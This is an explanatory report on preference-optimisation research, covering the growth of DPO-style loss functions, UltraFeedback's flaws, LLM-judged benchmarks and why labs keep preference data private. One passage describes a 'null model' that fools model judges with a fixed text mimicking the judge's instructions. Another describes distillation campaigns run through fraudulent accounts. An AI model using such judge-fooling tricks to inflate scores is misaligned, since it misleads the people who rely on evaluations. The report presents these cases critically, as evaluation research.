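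Researchers joke about how many loss functions there are. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) describes a "Zoo of Objectives", and Geng and Lambert's lecture slides, *Research in the Wild* (2026), call 2023 and 2024 the time of the "Algorithm Zoo". The slides also list "unstudied data details" from building Olmo 3. The model sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and length bias distorted its apparent progress on hallucination. The only comment on how to mix prompts is "wtf". This is one team's experience, and Geng and Lambert favour work on data, but it suggests that two years of new losses had left basic questions about data unanswered.

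### Language models that search for losses

Since 2024, researchers have also used language models to invent losses. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code for several known losses, along with the score each had achieved, and asked for a new one. A program checked that the proposed code ran, trained a model with it and reported the score to GPT-4, which then proposed another. They evaluated about 100 losses. Every run started from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model and used the same settings and the same public dataset of about 7,000 pairs.

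The loss they recommend, DiscoPOP, blends the DPO loss with an exponential one in proportions that depend on the margin. It scored 7.92 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades, compared with 7.89 for DPO. Another DPO model, which Hugging Face trained with the same recipe, scored 7.81, so the two DPO models differed by more than DiscoPOP gained.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark the search had not used, DiscoPOP's answers beat GPT-4's 13.2% of the time and DPO's did so 11.2% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so chance could explain the difference. The loss with the highest MT-Bench score in the search scored only 10.7%, slightly below DPO. It may have won the search partly by luck, as often happens when researchers try many candidates on one benchmark.

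Later work has reduced the compute needed for the search or applied it elsewhere. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) looks for losses on simulated-robot tasks, which need much less compute than training a language model, and then transfers them. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, had Gemini 3 Pro design variants of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. They evaluated GRPO and 63 variants on one machine with eight GPUs, always training on the same 5,000 mathematics problems. These problems have checkable answers, so this is not preference training, but it likewise keeps the data fixed while changing the algorithm.

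Xia and colleagues' best variant raised a weighted average over six benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. About 70% of that gain came from the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, where the number of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 of 30 (26.7%) to 13 (43.3%). The search also selected variants by this same weighted average, so the reported gain is probably too large.

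By July 2026, *AutoPref* (2026), which searches for preference losses for combinatorial problems, was describing this kind of search loop as a standard technique. A similar search over data is possible if a model does the labelling, but with human labellers, testing 64 ways of writing the instructions would mean collecting 64 sets of labels.

### Evidence about academic credit

Researchers can produce so many losses because each one takes few resources to develop. It is harder to establish whether the field also gives them more credit for losses than for data. The main studies of what the machine learning field rewards appeared before DPO, and none covered preference data, so applying their findings here is an inference.

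*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 53 people who build AI for fields such as health, farming and road safety. Interviewees in India, the United States and several African countries described models as the route to prestige, citations and jobs. Improvements to data were hard to track and seldom rewarded. Interviewees also said their courses had taught them to build models on clean, ready-made datasets, and one American academic said that computer scientists "are never trained" to think about data collection. If that is still true, many doctoral students know how to change a loss but have never designed a labelling task.

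In the study, 92% of interviewees had experienced at least one "data cascade", a problem with data that causes further trouble later. One robotics project, for example, lost four months of medical data because of missing documentation and unexplained format changes. But the 92% measures how common these problems were, and Sambasivan and colleagues don't report how many interviewees felt that data work went unrewarded. They also recruited people through professional networks and developer communities, and only nine of the 53 worked in academia.

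*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. It recorded every quality presented as a merit in over 3,500 sentences from their abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions. Performance appeared in 96% of papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. The novelty was mostly technical, meaning a new method or theorem. Very few papers claimed credit for applying an existing method to a new area, and researchers reused the same datasets for years without criticising them.

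A loss paper can offer all of these qualities. For example, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that SimPO, a modification of DPO, cut processing time by about 20% and scored up to 6.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than earlier methods. SimPO's creators tested it on Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. A new preference dataset can also improve performance, but it is harder to show that the gain will carry over to other models and that the dataset counts as technically new.

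Birhane and colleagues studied only highly cited papers, so they can't say whether little-cited or rejected papers stressed different qualities. The later study *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) leaves the link between values and citations to future work.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, an essay first posted in 2018, Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that peer review "places a premium on technical novelty". Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing what persuades reviewers, not defending the system. Lipton and Steinhardt also discuss the paper that introduced Adam, a popular training algorithm. It included a convergence theorem for a simpler kind of problem than the ones its readers cared about, and other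 researchers later found the proof to be wrong, although Adam itself worked well.

Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise papers that fail to identify where their gains come from. Authors often propose several changes at once without testing each separately, and the real cause may be more mundane, such as data preparation or tuning. In 2018, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom showed that better tuning was responsible for a series of improvements in language modelling that researchers had credited to new network designs, and that a design hardly changed since 1997 could achieve the best results. Researchers could make the same mistake with preference losses. Lipton and Steinhardt present their essay as a provocation rather than a balanced survey, and say that they have made these mistakes themselves.

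Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021) make the strongest claim about datasets in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, writing that papers solely about datasets rarely get through review at top venues. They cite earlier work but give no acceptance rates. They also describe a vicious circle. Once a dataset becomes a benchmark, researchers focus on comparing algorithms on it and see little need to explain the dataset itself. The poor documentation then makes people value data work even less. Researchers who build a dataset for a methods paper often have little space left to describe it, which may be one reason for the patchy reporting that the 2026 audits found.

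This evidence is consistent with academic credit favouring new loss functions, but it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. A direct test would compare acceptance rates for loss-function papers and preference-data papers of similar quality, and nobody appears to have done one.

### Data papers that succeed

Things have improved somewhat since Sambasivan and colleagues complained that conferences relegated datasets to benchmark papers and side tracks. In 2021 NeurIPS opened a peer-reviewed track for datasets and benchmarks. In 2024 that track gave its best-paper award to PRISM, a preference dataset for which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. A separate track may still carry less prestige than the main one, but a dataset paper can now succeed at a top conference.

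Successful datasets can also earn a lot of credit. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009, is one of the most cited works in machine learning. Hutchinson and colleagues note that a benchmark becomes more valuable as more people use it, because each new result gives others something to compare with. UltraFeedback has benefited in the same way. But building a dataset is risky for a small group, because most of the reward depends on whether other researchers adopt it.

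Papers about preference data have reached the main programmes too. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, examines which properties of preference pairs matter most. *When Data is the Algorithm*, accepted at ICLR 2026, compares five public preference datasets and combines parts of them into a smaller and better one.

Both papers show that reviewers will accept data as a subject, but they also share much of what makes a loss paper practical. Pan and colleagues analyse DPO theoretically as well as running experiments. *When Data is the Algorithm* reuses existing pairs and checks them with a reward model, so it needs no new human labels. The main obstacle may therefore be the cost of collecting human judgements, more than reviewers' dislike of data.

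Model-made data remove much of that cost. Delta Learning, the approach behind Olmo 3's pairs, needs no judge because the larger model's answer is assumed to be better. Geng and Lambert describe a version that uses models of only 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, so a student could make such a dataset about as cheaply as they could test a new loss. If cost is the main obstacle, papers on model-made preference data should become common while new human datasets stay rare. Open-recipe projects release mostly model-labelled data, which fits that prediction, although they have other reasons for doing so.

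### The case for loss research

Researchers also work on losses because a good one is useful. DPO is the best example, since it let groups that could not have run full RLHF do preference training. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) used DPO because it needed less computing and let the researchers collect data on one set of machines and train on another. They expected reinforcement learning on fresh answers to work better, but DPO fit their compute budget. SimPO saves less, but it does so every time someone uses it.

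A formula is also easier to reuse than a dataset, because anyone can apply DPO to preference pairs in any language, on any subject and from any model. Anthropic's 2022 comparisons contain answers from long-outdated models, and if on-policy data matter as much as some researchers think, those comparisons become less useful with each new generation of models. More general formulas can extend this advantage. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) derives a family of losses that includes DPO as a special case and needs no additional computing. In its experiments, losses from this family improved on DPO in both win rate and variety of answers, whereas earlier generalisations had improved one at the expense of the other.

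Work on losses can also expose hidden assumptions. *An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation* (2025) notes that IPO's creators introduced it to address overfitting in RLHF and DPO. The problem is easiest to see when a pair has only one label, as most do. If A always beats B in the data, the Bradley-Terry model can always fit the data better by giving A a still higher score. Widening the gap therefore keeps lowering DPO's loss, even if the model drifts far from its reference model. IPO instead sets a target for the gap, which is why its loss in the table rises again after $u=1$. More labels for each pair would also help by showing how often people disagree, but unlike IPO, they cost money.

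Other weaknesses would remain even if researchers collected more comparisons. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* points out that losses like DPO tie the chosen and rejected answers together through a single margin, which makes them hard to control separately. This helps explain why DPO can make both answers less likely while its loss goes down.

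## How shared datasets and benchmarks favour comparisons of losses

Testing a loss function requires training a model with it on preference data and then scoring the result. Most researchers who propose a loss reuse both the data and the scoring method from earlier papers, which makes results easier to compare. But the usual results table has one row per loss and the same data throughout, so it can't show whether better data would improve the results.

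### The standard experiment

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) ran a typical experiment of this kind in *SimPO*. They started with two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and prepared each in two ways. In one setup, they made their own SFT model from public conversations and trained it on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In the other, they took the chat model that Meta or Mistral had released and used only UltraFeedback's prompts. The chat model answered each prompt five times, another model scored the answers, and the best and worst answers formed a preference pair, which made the data close to on-policy.

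In each setup, Meng and colleagues trained with nine losses, including SimPO and DPO. One table lists the formulas, and the next gives each loss's scores on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Such runs take little compute. For a later model based on Gemma 2, they report training on 50,000 examples in 16 hours on one H100 chip.

Much of this setup comes from *Zephyr* (2023), in which Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face applied DPO to UltraFeedback and tested the result on MT-Bench and the first AlpacaEval. Others adopted the same setup. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used the same pairs, and even Pan and colleagues, who study data, took about nine in ten of their prompts from UltraFeedback.

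Shared datasets make it easier to compare losses. If two models start from the same SFT model and train on the same pairs, any difference in their scores must come from the loss, its tuning or chance. If every group collected its own comparisons, readers could not tell a better loss from better labellers. A shared dataset also lets a group check its own DPO run against published ones and catch mistakes in its code. Meng and colleagues encouraged others to adopt their settings for this reason, and they tuned the rival losses as well as their own.

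### How UltraFeedback was made

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets to build a large preference dataset without the cost of human labellers. The sources included real users' conversations with ChatGPT, standard language-processing tasks, and questions designed to elicit false answers.

They then assembled 17 models, from GPT-4 down to small open ones such as Alpaca 7B, and picked four at random to answer each prompt. To vary the answers further, they added a randomly chosen principle to each model's instructions. They gave GPT-4 the four answers together, and it rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. GPT-4 also critiqued each answer individually and gave it an overall score.

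DPO needs pairs, so Tunstall and colleagues converted the ratings into them. Suppose four answers have average scores of 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 2. The first becomes the chosen answer, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one. The pair might contain two answers that GPT-4 scored almost equally, or a good answer and a bad one. The DPO loss treats both cases alike. Tunstall and colleagues picked the rejected answer at random, instead of always using the worst one, to make the data more varied and the training task harder.

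Cui and colleagues also had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, 100 of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, about as often as the students agreed with one another (55% to 58%). None of these rates is very high, though chance would give only 33% because ties were allowed. Training on UltraFeedback still teaches a model to imitate GPT-4's preferences, so a paper that uses the dataset shows how well a loss transfers those preferences to a smaller model.

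### Wrong scores and leaked test questions

Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, found a fault in the scores by sorting the chosen answers by rating and reading the top ones. Some had the maximum overall score of 10 but a highly negative critique. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. If each example comes from a different prompt, only around 3% of the prompts are affected, but converting the answers to pairs makes the problem worse because an answer with a false 10 will usually become the chosen answer.

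Argilla found the same mismatch in the pairs used for Zephyr. Tunstall and colleagues say they chose answers by their mean score across aspects, which the faulty overall scores should not have affected, so the published description may not match the published file. Argilla built its own version of the pairs from the aspect ratings and trained a model called Notus on that version.

The second fault is overlap with a test. Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback using every question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They checked for leaked test questions by searching for matching runs of 13 words, but only against three other test sets. They removed 48 examples and advised users to check their own benchmarks before training.

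In the Tülu 2 paper, *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) noticed the overlap between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, and left out TruthfulQA results for every model trained on UltraFeedback. Tunstall and colleagues reported a TruthfulQA score for Zephyr, which was the highest among the models of its size in their table.

The overlap may have done less damage than it seems. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model on only the 811 TruthfulQA prompts in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, its truthfulness score fell from 56.6 to 55.7. Training on prompts from FLAN, a collection of ordinary language tasks, raised it to 62.4, and training on the full dataset raised it to 69.3. Most of the gain therefore probably came from other data, though 811 pairs may be too few to change a model much. Later data are cleaner, and *SmolTulu* (2024) reports contamination rates of 0.61% for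 TruthfulQA and 1.24% for AlpacaEval in the preference mixture for Tülu 3.

### When a reward model disagrees with the label

*When Data is the Algorithm*, the ICLR 2026 paper on five open preference datasets, checked labels on a much larger scale. It used a reward model called FsfairX to score both answers in every pair and counted how often the chosen one scored higher. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback, this happened only 70% to 80% of the time. The rate was higher in the fifth, which contains code with deliberately inserted bugs that make the worse answer easier to spot. The four results are not fully independent, because one of those datasets, the Tülu 3 mixture, overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback.

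It would be a mistake to conclude that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong. The reward model makes errors too. Suppose that the labels and the reward model each pick the better answer 85% of the time and that their errors are unrelated. They would agree on

$$0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.745$$

or about 75% of pairs, although only 15% of the labels were wrong. In many other pairs neither answer is clearly better. GPT-4 often gave two answers the same score, and the conversion then had to pick one of them arbitrarily.

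Disagreement can also reflect different values. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with several scorers. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer trained to recognise safe answers agreed only 45.2% of the time. In the lock example, scoring for helpfulness would favour the instructions and scoring for caution would favour the refusal, even if neither scorer misread anything. The evidence for a conflict between helpfulness and safety is fairly weak, because it comes from a single safety scorer whose result was only slightly below the 50% expected by chance, and many of the pairs may not raise a safety issue.

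*When Data is the Algorithm* calls its reward model, FsfairX, independent, but FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback and may have learned some of the dataset's mistakes. One of the general-purpose models in *Helpful or Safe?* had not seen UltraFeedback, and its 73.0% suggests that the finding holds anyway. Removing the disputed pairs raised average benchmark scores by about 0.5 to 1.5 points, so some of their labels probably are harmful, although removing near-ties could have had the same effect.

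### How the three benchmarks work

All three benchmarks use a language model as the judge, since human judges would be slow and expensive. Meng and colleagues ran them as follows.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 805, from five datasets | 500, mostly technical problems | 80, each with a follow-up |
| Compared with | GPT-4 Turbo's answers | Answers from an early GPT-4 | Nothing |
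| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
| Score | Win rate, raw and length-controlled | Win rate | Average rating from 1 to 10 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the judge sees a question with two answers, one from the model being tested and one from GPT-4 Turbo, and picks the better one. A win rate of 30% means the judge preferred the tested model's answers 30% of the time. Arena-Hard works similarly, with harder questions selected from real conversations on Chatbot Arena. Its judge sees each pair of answers once in each order, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

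In MT-Bench, the judge rates each answer on its own rather than against an opponent's, which makes the scores cluster. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral's released chat model with nine losses, GPT-4's ratings all fell between 7.5 and 7.8, and the chat model had scored 7.5 before this training. The choice of judge affected the ratings more than the choice of loss did. For the models they trained from the Mistral base model, switching from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo lowered every rating by 1.3 to 1.7 points, while the ratings for the best and worst losses differed by at most 0.7 under either judge.

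### Length and style

Model judges like long answers, and preference training tends to make answers longer. The length-controlled win rate tries to separate the two. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). They fit a statistical model to the judge's decisions, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a + b\,\tanh(\Delta/s) + c_x\big)$$

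Here $a$ is the tested model's quality relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the typical size of that difference, and $c_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of question $x$. The number $b$ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted wins over all the questions when $\Delta$ is set to zero.

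Suppose $a$ is −0.4, $b$ is 1, and the model's answers are longer than the baseline's by $s$. Ignoring difficulty, the predicted raw win rate is σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Removing the length term lowers it to σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model now loses to GPT-4 Turbo.

Correcting win rates for length changes how losses rank. In Meng and colleagues' table for Mistral's chat model, a loss called CPO ranked second of nine by raw win rate but eighth by length-controlled win rate. Dubois and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 Turbo to be more concise or more verbose moved its raw win rate between 23% and 64%, but its length-controlled rate only between 42% and 52%.

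Length control doesn't correct for other aspects of style, such as headings, lists or a confident tone. In *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 Interconnects blog post, Lambert describes models trained with PPO that scored highly on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were "extremely yappy and a little unhinged", and warns against trusting such scores blindly.

The most extreme demonstration is the "null model" in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which ignores the question and always returns the same text. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers designed the text to imitate the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge mixed up which answer was which. This was a deliberate attack that training is unlikely to produce by accident, whatever the loss. But it shows that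 a model can score highly on all three benchmarks without answering a single question, which is a reason to read some of the outputs before believing a small gain.

Comparisons with human judges give a better idea of ordinary errors. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 and people judge the same answers from their own model and its rivals. Averaged over three test sets, the model won 67.3% of the time according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to people. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions happened to cancel out. On one test set, GPT-4 gave the model a 61% win rate and people gave it 46%, while on another GPT-4 gave it 57% and people gave it 68%. Each test set supplied at most 100 pairs, so some of these differences may be chance.

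### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Even with perfect judges, a comparison on UltraFeedback would show only which loss works best on UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues' four setups vary the starting model and the source of the answers, but all use the same prompts. *When Data is the Algorithm* classifies nearly half of those prompts as requests for information and under 4% as mathematics. Cui and colleagues didn't deliberately include any conversations about safety, so the comparison would be unlikely to reveal that a loss was unusually good at teaching a model when to refuse.

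Researchers can also fit a loss to a dataset's quirks without meaning to. If GPT-4 rated longer answers higher in UltraFeedback, a loss that corrects for length can correct that bias, but it might gain nothing on pairs whose answers are equally long. Tuning adds to the problem, because the ranges that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO's two settings worked well in all four setups but may not suit other prompts. And as in GPT-4's search for losses, when researchers try many candidates on the same 805 questions, some will score well by chance.

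The training data and the benchmarks also share a bias, because GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A loss that fits a model more closely to GPT-4's preferences, including its preference for longer answers, will tend to produce better scores on both benchmarks. Higher-quality human labels could even lower the scores if people's preferences differed from GPT-4's.

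The standard table also has no column for better data. Meng and colleagues found that using a stronger reward model to choose the best and worst answers gave "significantly improved performance". They mention this finding about data construction in a footnote and describe it in appendices. They used the stronger reward model for their best-known result, the Gemma 2 model. A researcher who had found only the better reward model would have needed a different table, with one loss and a row for each dataset. Such tables appear in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and *When Data is the Algorithm*, for example, but are much rarer. Software also encourages researchers to compare losses. Lambert noted in the 2024 post that TRL, a popular training library, already offered seven losses for DPO training.

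Machine learning researchers had this habit long before DPO. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) used records from Papers With Code to track which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. In most research areas, work concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, many borrowed from other areas. Researchers kept creating new datasets, but their colleagues seldom adopted them. The trend was weaker in language processing than in computer vision, and the study came too early to include preference data. Together, these limits mean it shows only that UltraFeedback's position is not unusual in machine learning.

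### Benchmarks in 2026

Recent papers rely less on model judges. *When Data is the Algorithm* uses 14 benchmarks, but none of the three chat benchmarks. They include MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and IFEval (following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit). Xia and colleagues' 2026 search for new algorithms also measured success with mathematics problems. These examples aren't a survey, and the older benchmarks are still in use. The Allen Institute reported AlpacaEval 2 for Olmo 3 in late 2025, and Arena-Hard's creators released a second version that year with new questions, newer judges and a correction for style. MT-Bench has held up least well, since strong models had long been scoring close to its maximum.

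Benchmarks with checkable answers don't rely on a judge that can be misled, but they miss much of what preference training changes. In the Tülu 2 experiments, Ivison and colleagues found that DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on the first AlpacaEval from 73.9% to 85.1%, while its MMLU score went from 50.4 to 50.7. Some of that 11-point gain may have been due to length, as the answers also became 15% longer, but a benchmark like MMLU would have missed the rest of the gain too.

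TruthfulQA is also still in use. *When Data is the Algorithm* combined parts of the five datasets into a first new mixture. With this mixture, the Llama model's largest gain over the Tülu 3 data was on TruthfulQA, where its score rose from 56.8 to 61.5. About 15% of the mixture came from UltraFeedback.

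## Why developers keep preference data private

Academic researchers mostly reuse public datasets, while frontier developers pay for large numbers of new comparisons and keep nearly all of them private. OpenAI gave the clearest public explanation in March 2023. Its GPT-4 technical report left out the training method, dataset construction and much else, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that week that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected safety to matter more later.

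OpenAI was explaining why it withheld details about GPT-4 as a whole, and few developers have said even that much about preference data in particular. Outsiders have to infer most of the other reasons. *When Data is the Algorithm*, for example, attributes the secrecy to "licensing restrictions or intellectual property concerns" but cites no source. A valid reason for withholding data can also fail to justify all of a developer's secrecy, because a company that can't release its preference pairs may still be able to describe how it made them.

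### Contracts with data vendors

Many developers hire specialist companies to recruit and manage labellers. Reuters reported in 2025 that two of the biggest, Surge AI and Scale AI, had revenues of over $1 billion and about $870 million in 2024. Those figures cover all kinds of data work, not only preference comparisons.

Lambert describes how a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might go. The developer first has to find a vendor with available labellers. Vendors favour customers with big budgets or famous names, so a newcomer may have to wait. However, vendors often discount the first batches to win repeat business. The two sides then agree on detailed instructions, including what to do in unusual cases. The developer has to book labellers for mathematics or code weeks ahead, so it is hard to postpone the work if the model isn't ready.

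The comparisons then arrive in weekly batches for about six weeks. In the first weeks, the developer trains on what it has received and tells the vendor what to change. It usually throws out more of these early batches than of later ones. By week four or five, it hopes to see the model improve. An inexperienced team may see no improvement and still have to keep collecting comparisons between answers from a model it has little confidence in.

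At an illustrative price of $5 per comparison, a six-week, $500,000 contract buys 100,000 comparisons, delivered in weekly batches of about 16,700. If the developer discards half of the first two batches, it loses about 16,700 comparisons, and the remaining ones effectively cost $6 each. At $5 each, Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost about $7 million. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never contributes to a final model.

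The default terms of contracts for preference data often forbid the buyer to release the data openly. A small team could therefore buy a dataset intending to share it, then discover that the contract forbids this. Lambert describes the experience of buying such data but doesn't quote a contract or say how common the ban is.

A company that has signed such a contract has a good reason to withhold the pairs. But companies can negotiate a default term. Nvidia, for example, made its HelpSteer2 dataset in partnership with Scale AI and released it under a licence that permits commercial use. The largest customers, which include some of the most secretive developers, should have the most bargaining power, so their contracts probably reflect what they want as much as what the vendors insist on.

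The contracts also don't seem to prevent a developer from describing its data. OpenAI hired some of its InstructGPT labellers through Scale AI and published the instructions it gave them, and Meta published detailed statistics on the comparisons it collected for Llama 2. If a developer doesn't name its supplier, outsiders can't always rely on vendors' publicity to identify it. Lambert reports that some vendors have listed as customers companies that had never worked with them.

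### Competition

A competitor who downloads a preference dataset can train on it the same day, without paying for the batches the original developer discarded or waiting for good ones to be collected. Meta benefited this way when it used Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons for Llama 2.

Developers also seem to worry that labelling work could reveal their research priorities. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties with the company, which it had intended to pay about $200 million that year. Reuters's anonymous sources said Meta's competitors feared that Scale's work for them could expose their priorities to Meta. Scale said it was committed to protecting its customers' data. If the report is right, Google was willing to disrupt its own data supply to keep its plans private.

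Later that month, *Business Insider* reported that Scale had left thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Several were Google manuals marked confidential, which described weaknesses in Bard, its chatbot at the time, and told workers how to help fix them. Another document listed 700 prompts for improving xAI's chatbot as a conversation partner. A competitor who read these documents would have learned what Google and xAI were trying to improve without seeing any preference pairs.

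How much a competitor gains depends on what the developer publishes.

| What the developer publishes | What a competitor gains |
|---|---|
| The loss function | A formula to try on its own data |
| The number of comparisons and the labellers' countries | A rough idea of the budget |
| The topics of the prompts | Hints about which skills or products come next |
| The labelling instructions | The developer's priorities, and a document to adapt |
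| The pairs | Prompts, answers and judgements to train on at once |

Anthropic warned investors about copying in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed in October for its share offering. According to the summary in *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), Anthropic wrote that others had tried to copy, distil or reverse-engineer its models, including by sending them systematic queries. It said this could make its products less distinctive, help competitors launch cheaper ones, and reproduce its models' abilities without its safety controls.

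These warnings concern Anthropic's models, but it's reasonable to infer that they also apply to its preference data, which help produce the behaviour that others want to copy. However, companies use such filings to list almost anything that could go wrong, and Anthropic's risk factors run to nearly 100 pages, so the warnings don't show how much concern about copying affects what it publishes. Its duties to shareholders don't obviously require secrecy either, because as a public benefit corporation it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

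Competition is a good reason to withhold recent preference pairs and perhaps the newest labelling instructions and prompt topics. It's a much weaker reason to withhold how often labellers agreed or how the developer screened them. The competitive value of the data also falls as they go out of date, so competition alone can hardly explain why OpenAI still hasn't released the InstructGPT comparisons from 2022. Many of the prompts came from customers, and preparing an old dataset for release takes staff time and brings the company little in return.

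Some information may stay private because nobody has asked for it. Wan and colleagues note that when companies were first asked to report to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2024, every company that had also been scored in 2023 made new information public. They conclude that how much a company discloses now depends mostly on how much it cares about transparency, citing IBM's score of 95 out of 100. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies tend to disclose more, so IBM may face different commercial pressures from OpenAI or Google.

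### Copyright and privacy

Copyright gives developers a reason to be cautious about all training data. The copyright blog post *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that courts have not yet settled how some copyright doctrines and open-source licences apply to model training. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that authors brought over pirated books. Publishing training data makes it easier for other rights holders to find their work in it.

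Copyright is less of a concern for preference data than for the web pages and books used in the first stage of training, because models write most of the answers. The risk is mainly in the prompts, for instance when a user pastes in a newspaper article and asks for a summary. A developer could leave such prompts out and release the rest. Copyright is also a poor reason to withhold a description of the data, since stating what share of the prompts contained pasted text would not reproduce anyone's work.

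Privacy is a stronger reason, at least for data that come from users. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and many applications have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert notes that companies may use these choices for training or only to compare models. The conversations behind the choices can cover users' health, work or family, and deleting names doesn't always protect the people involved. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of usernames, and *The New York Times* soon identified one user from her searches.

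Another legal obstacle applies in the United States. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that, according to Anthropic, a Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts giving some kinds of data to people and companies with certain ties to China. A developer can't check who downloads a public file, so the rule could block the release of any user conversations it covers. No developer appears to have cited the rule as a reason for withholding preference data.

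Privacy justifies withholding users' comparisons if those users never agreed to publication. It is a weaker reason to withhold Llama 2's comparisons, because Meta paid labellers to write the prompts. It is also weaker when users consent. Chatbot Arena, for example, warns visitors that it may share their conversations, and it has published some of them with the votes.

Labellers deserve privacy too. The documents that *Business Insider* found included workers' personal email addresses and lists of people suspected of cheating. But a developer can replace names with random codes, and readers could still measure how often labellers agreed. OpenAI published the ages and countries of its InstructGPT labellers as percentages, without identifying any of them.

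### The dispute over distillation

Many preference datasets involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. UltraFeedback, for example, uses ratings from GPT-4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. A developer that has broken this rule has an obvious reason not to disclose which model labelled its data, although outsiders would find that motive very hard to document.

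In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's capabilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. Grades like these are easy to turn into preference pairs.

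Anthropic complains that distillation lets competitors acquire a model's abilities far faster and more cheaply than by developing them. *License to Distill*, a legal analysis published by the investment firm Variant, interprets Anthropic as saying in effect that such distillation is illegal, and examines whether it is. Using fake accounts and ignoring the terms of service can be a breach of contract. Copyright may help Anthropic less, because US law doesn't protect text without a human author.

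In an open letter about open-weight models, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the signatories defend distillation as "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation" and as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. They ask policymakers not to confuse legitimate techniques with misappropriation. Anthropic did not sign the letter and published its own response.

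The two sides are closer than this suggests. Anthropic's report says that distillation *can* serve illicit purposes, which leaves room for legitimate ones, and the letter acknowledges that misappropriation exists. They disagree about where to draw the line between legitimate distillation and misappropriation. A student who trains a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers is using the same technique as a company that collects millions through fake accounts, so the line has to depend on permission, scale or purpose.

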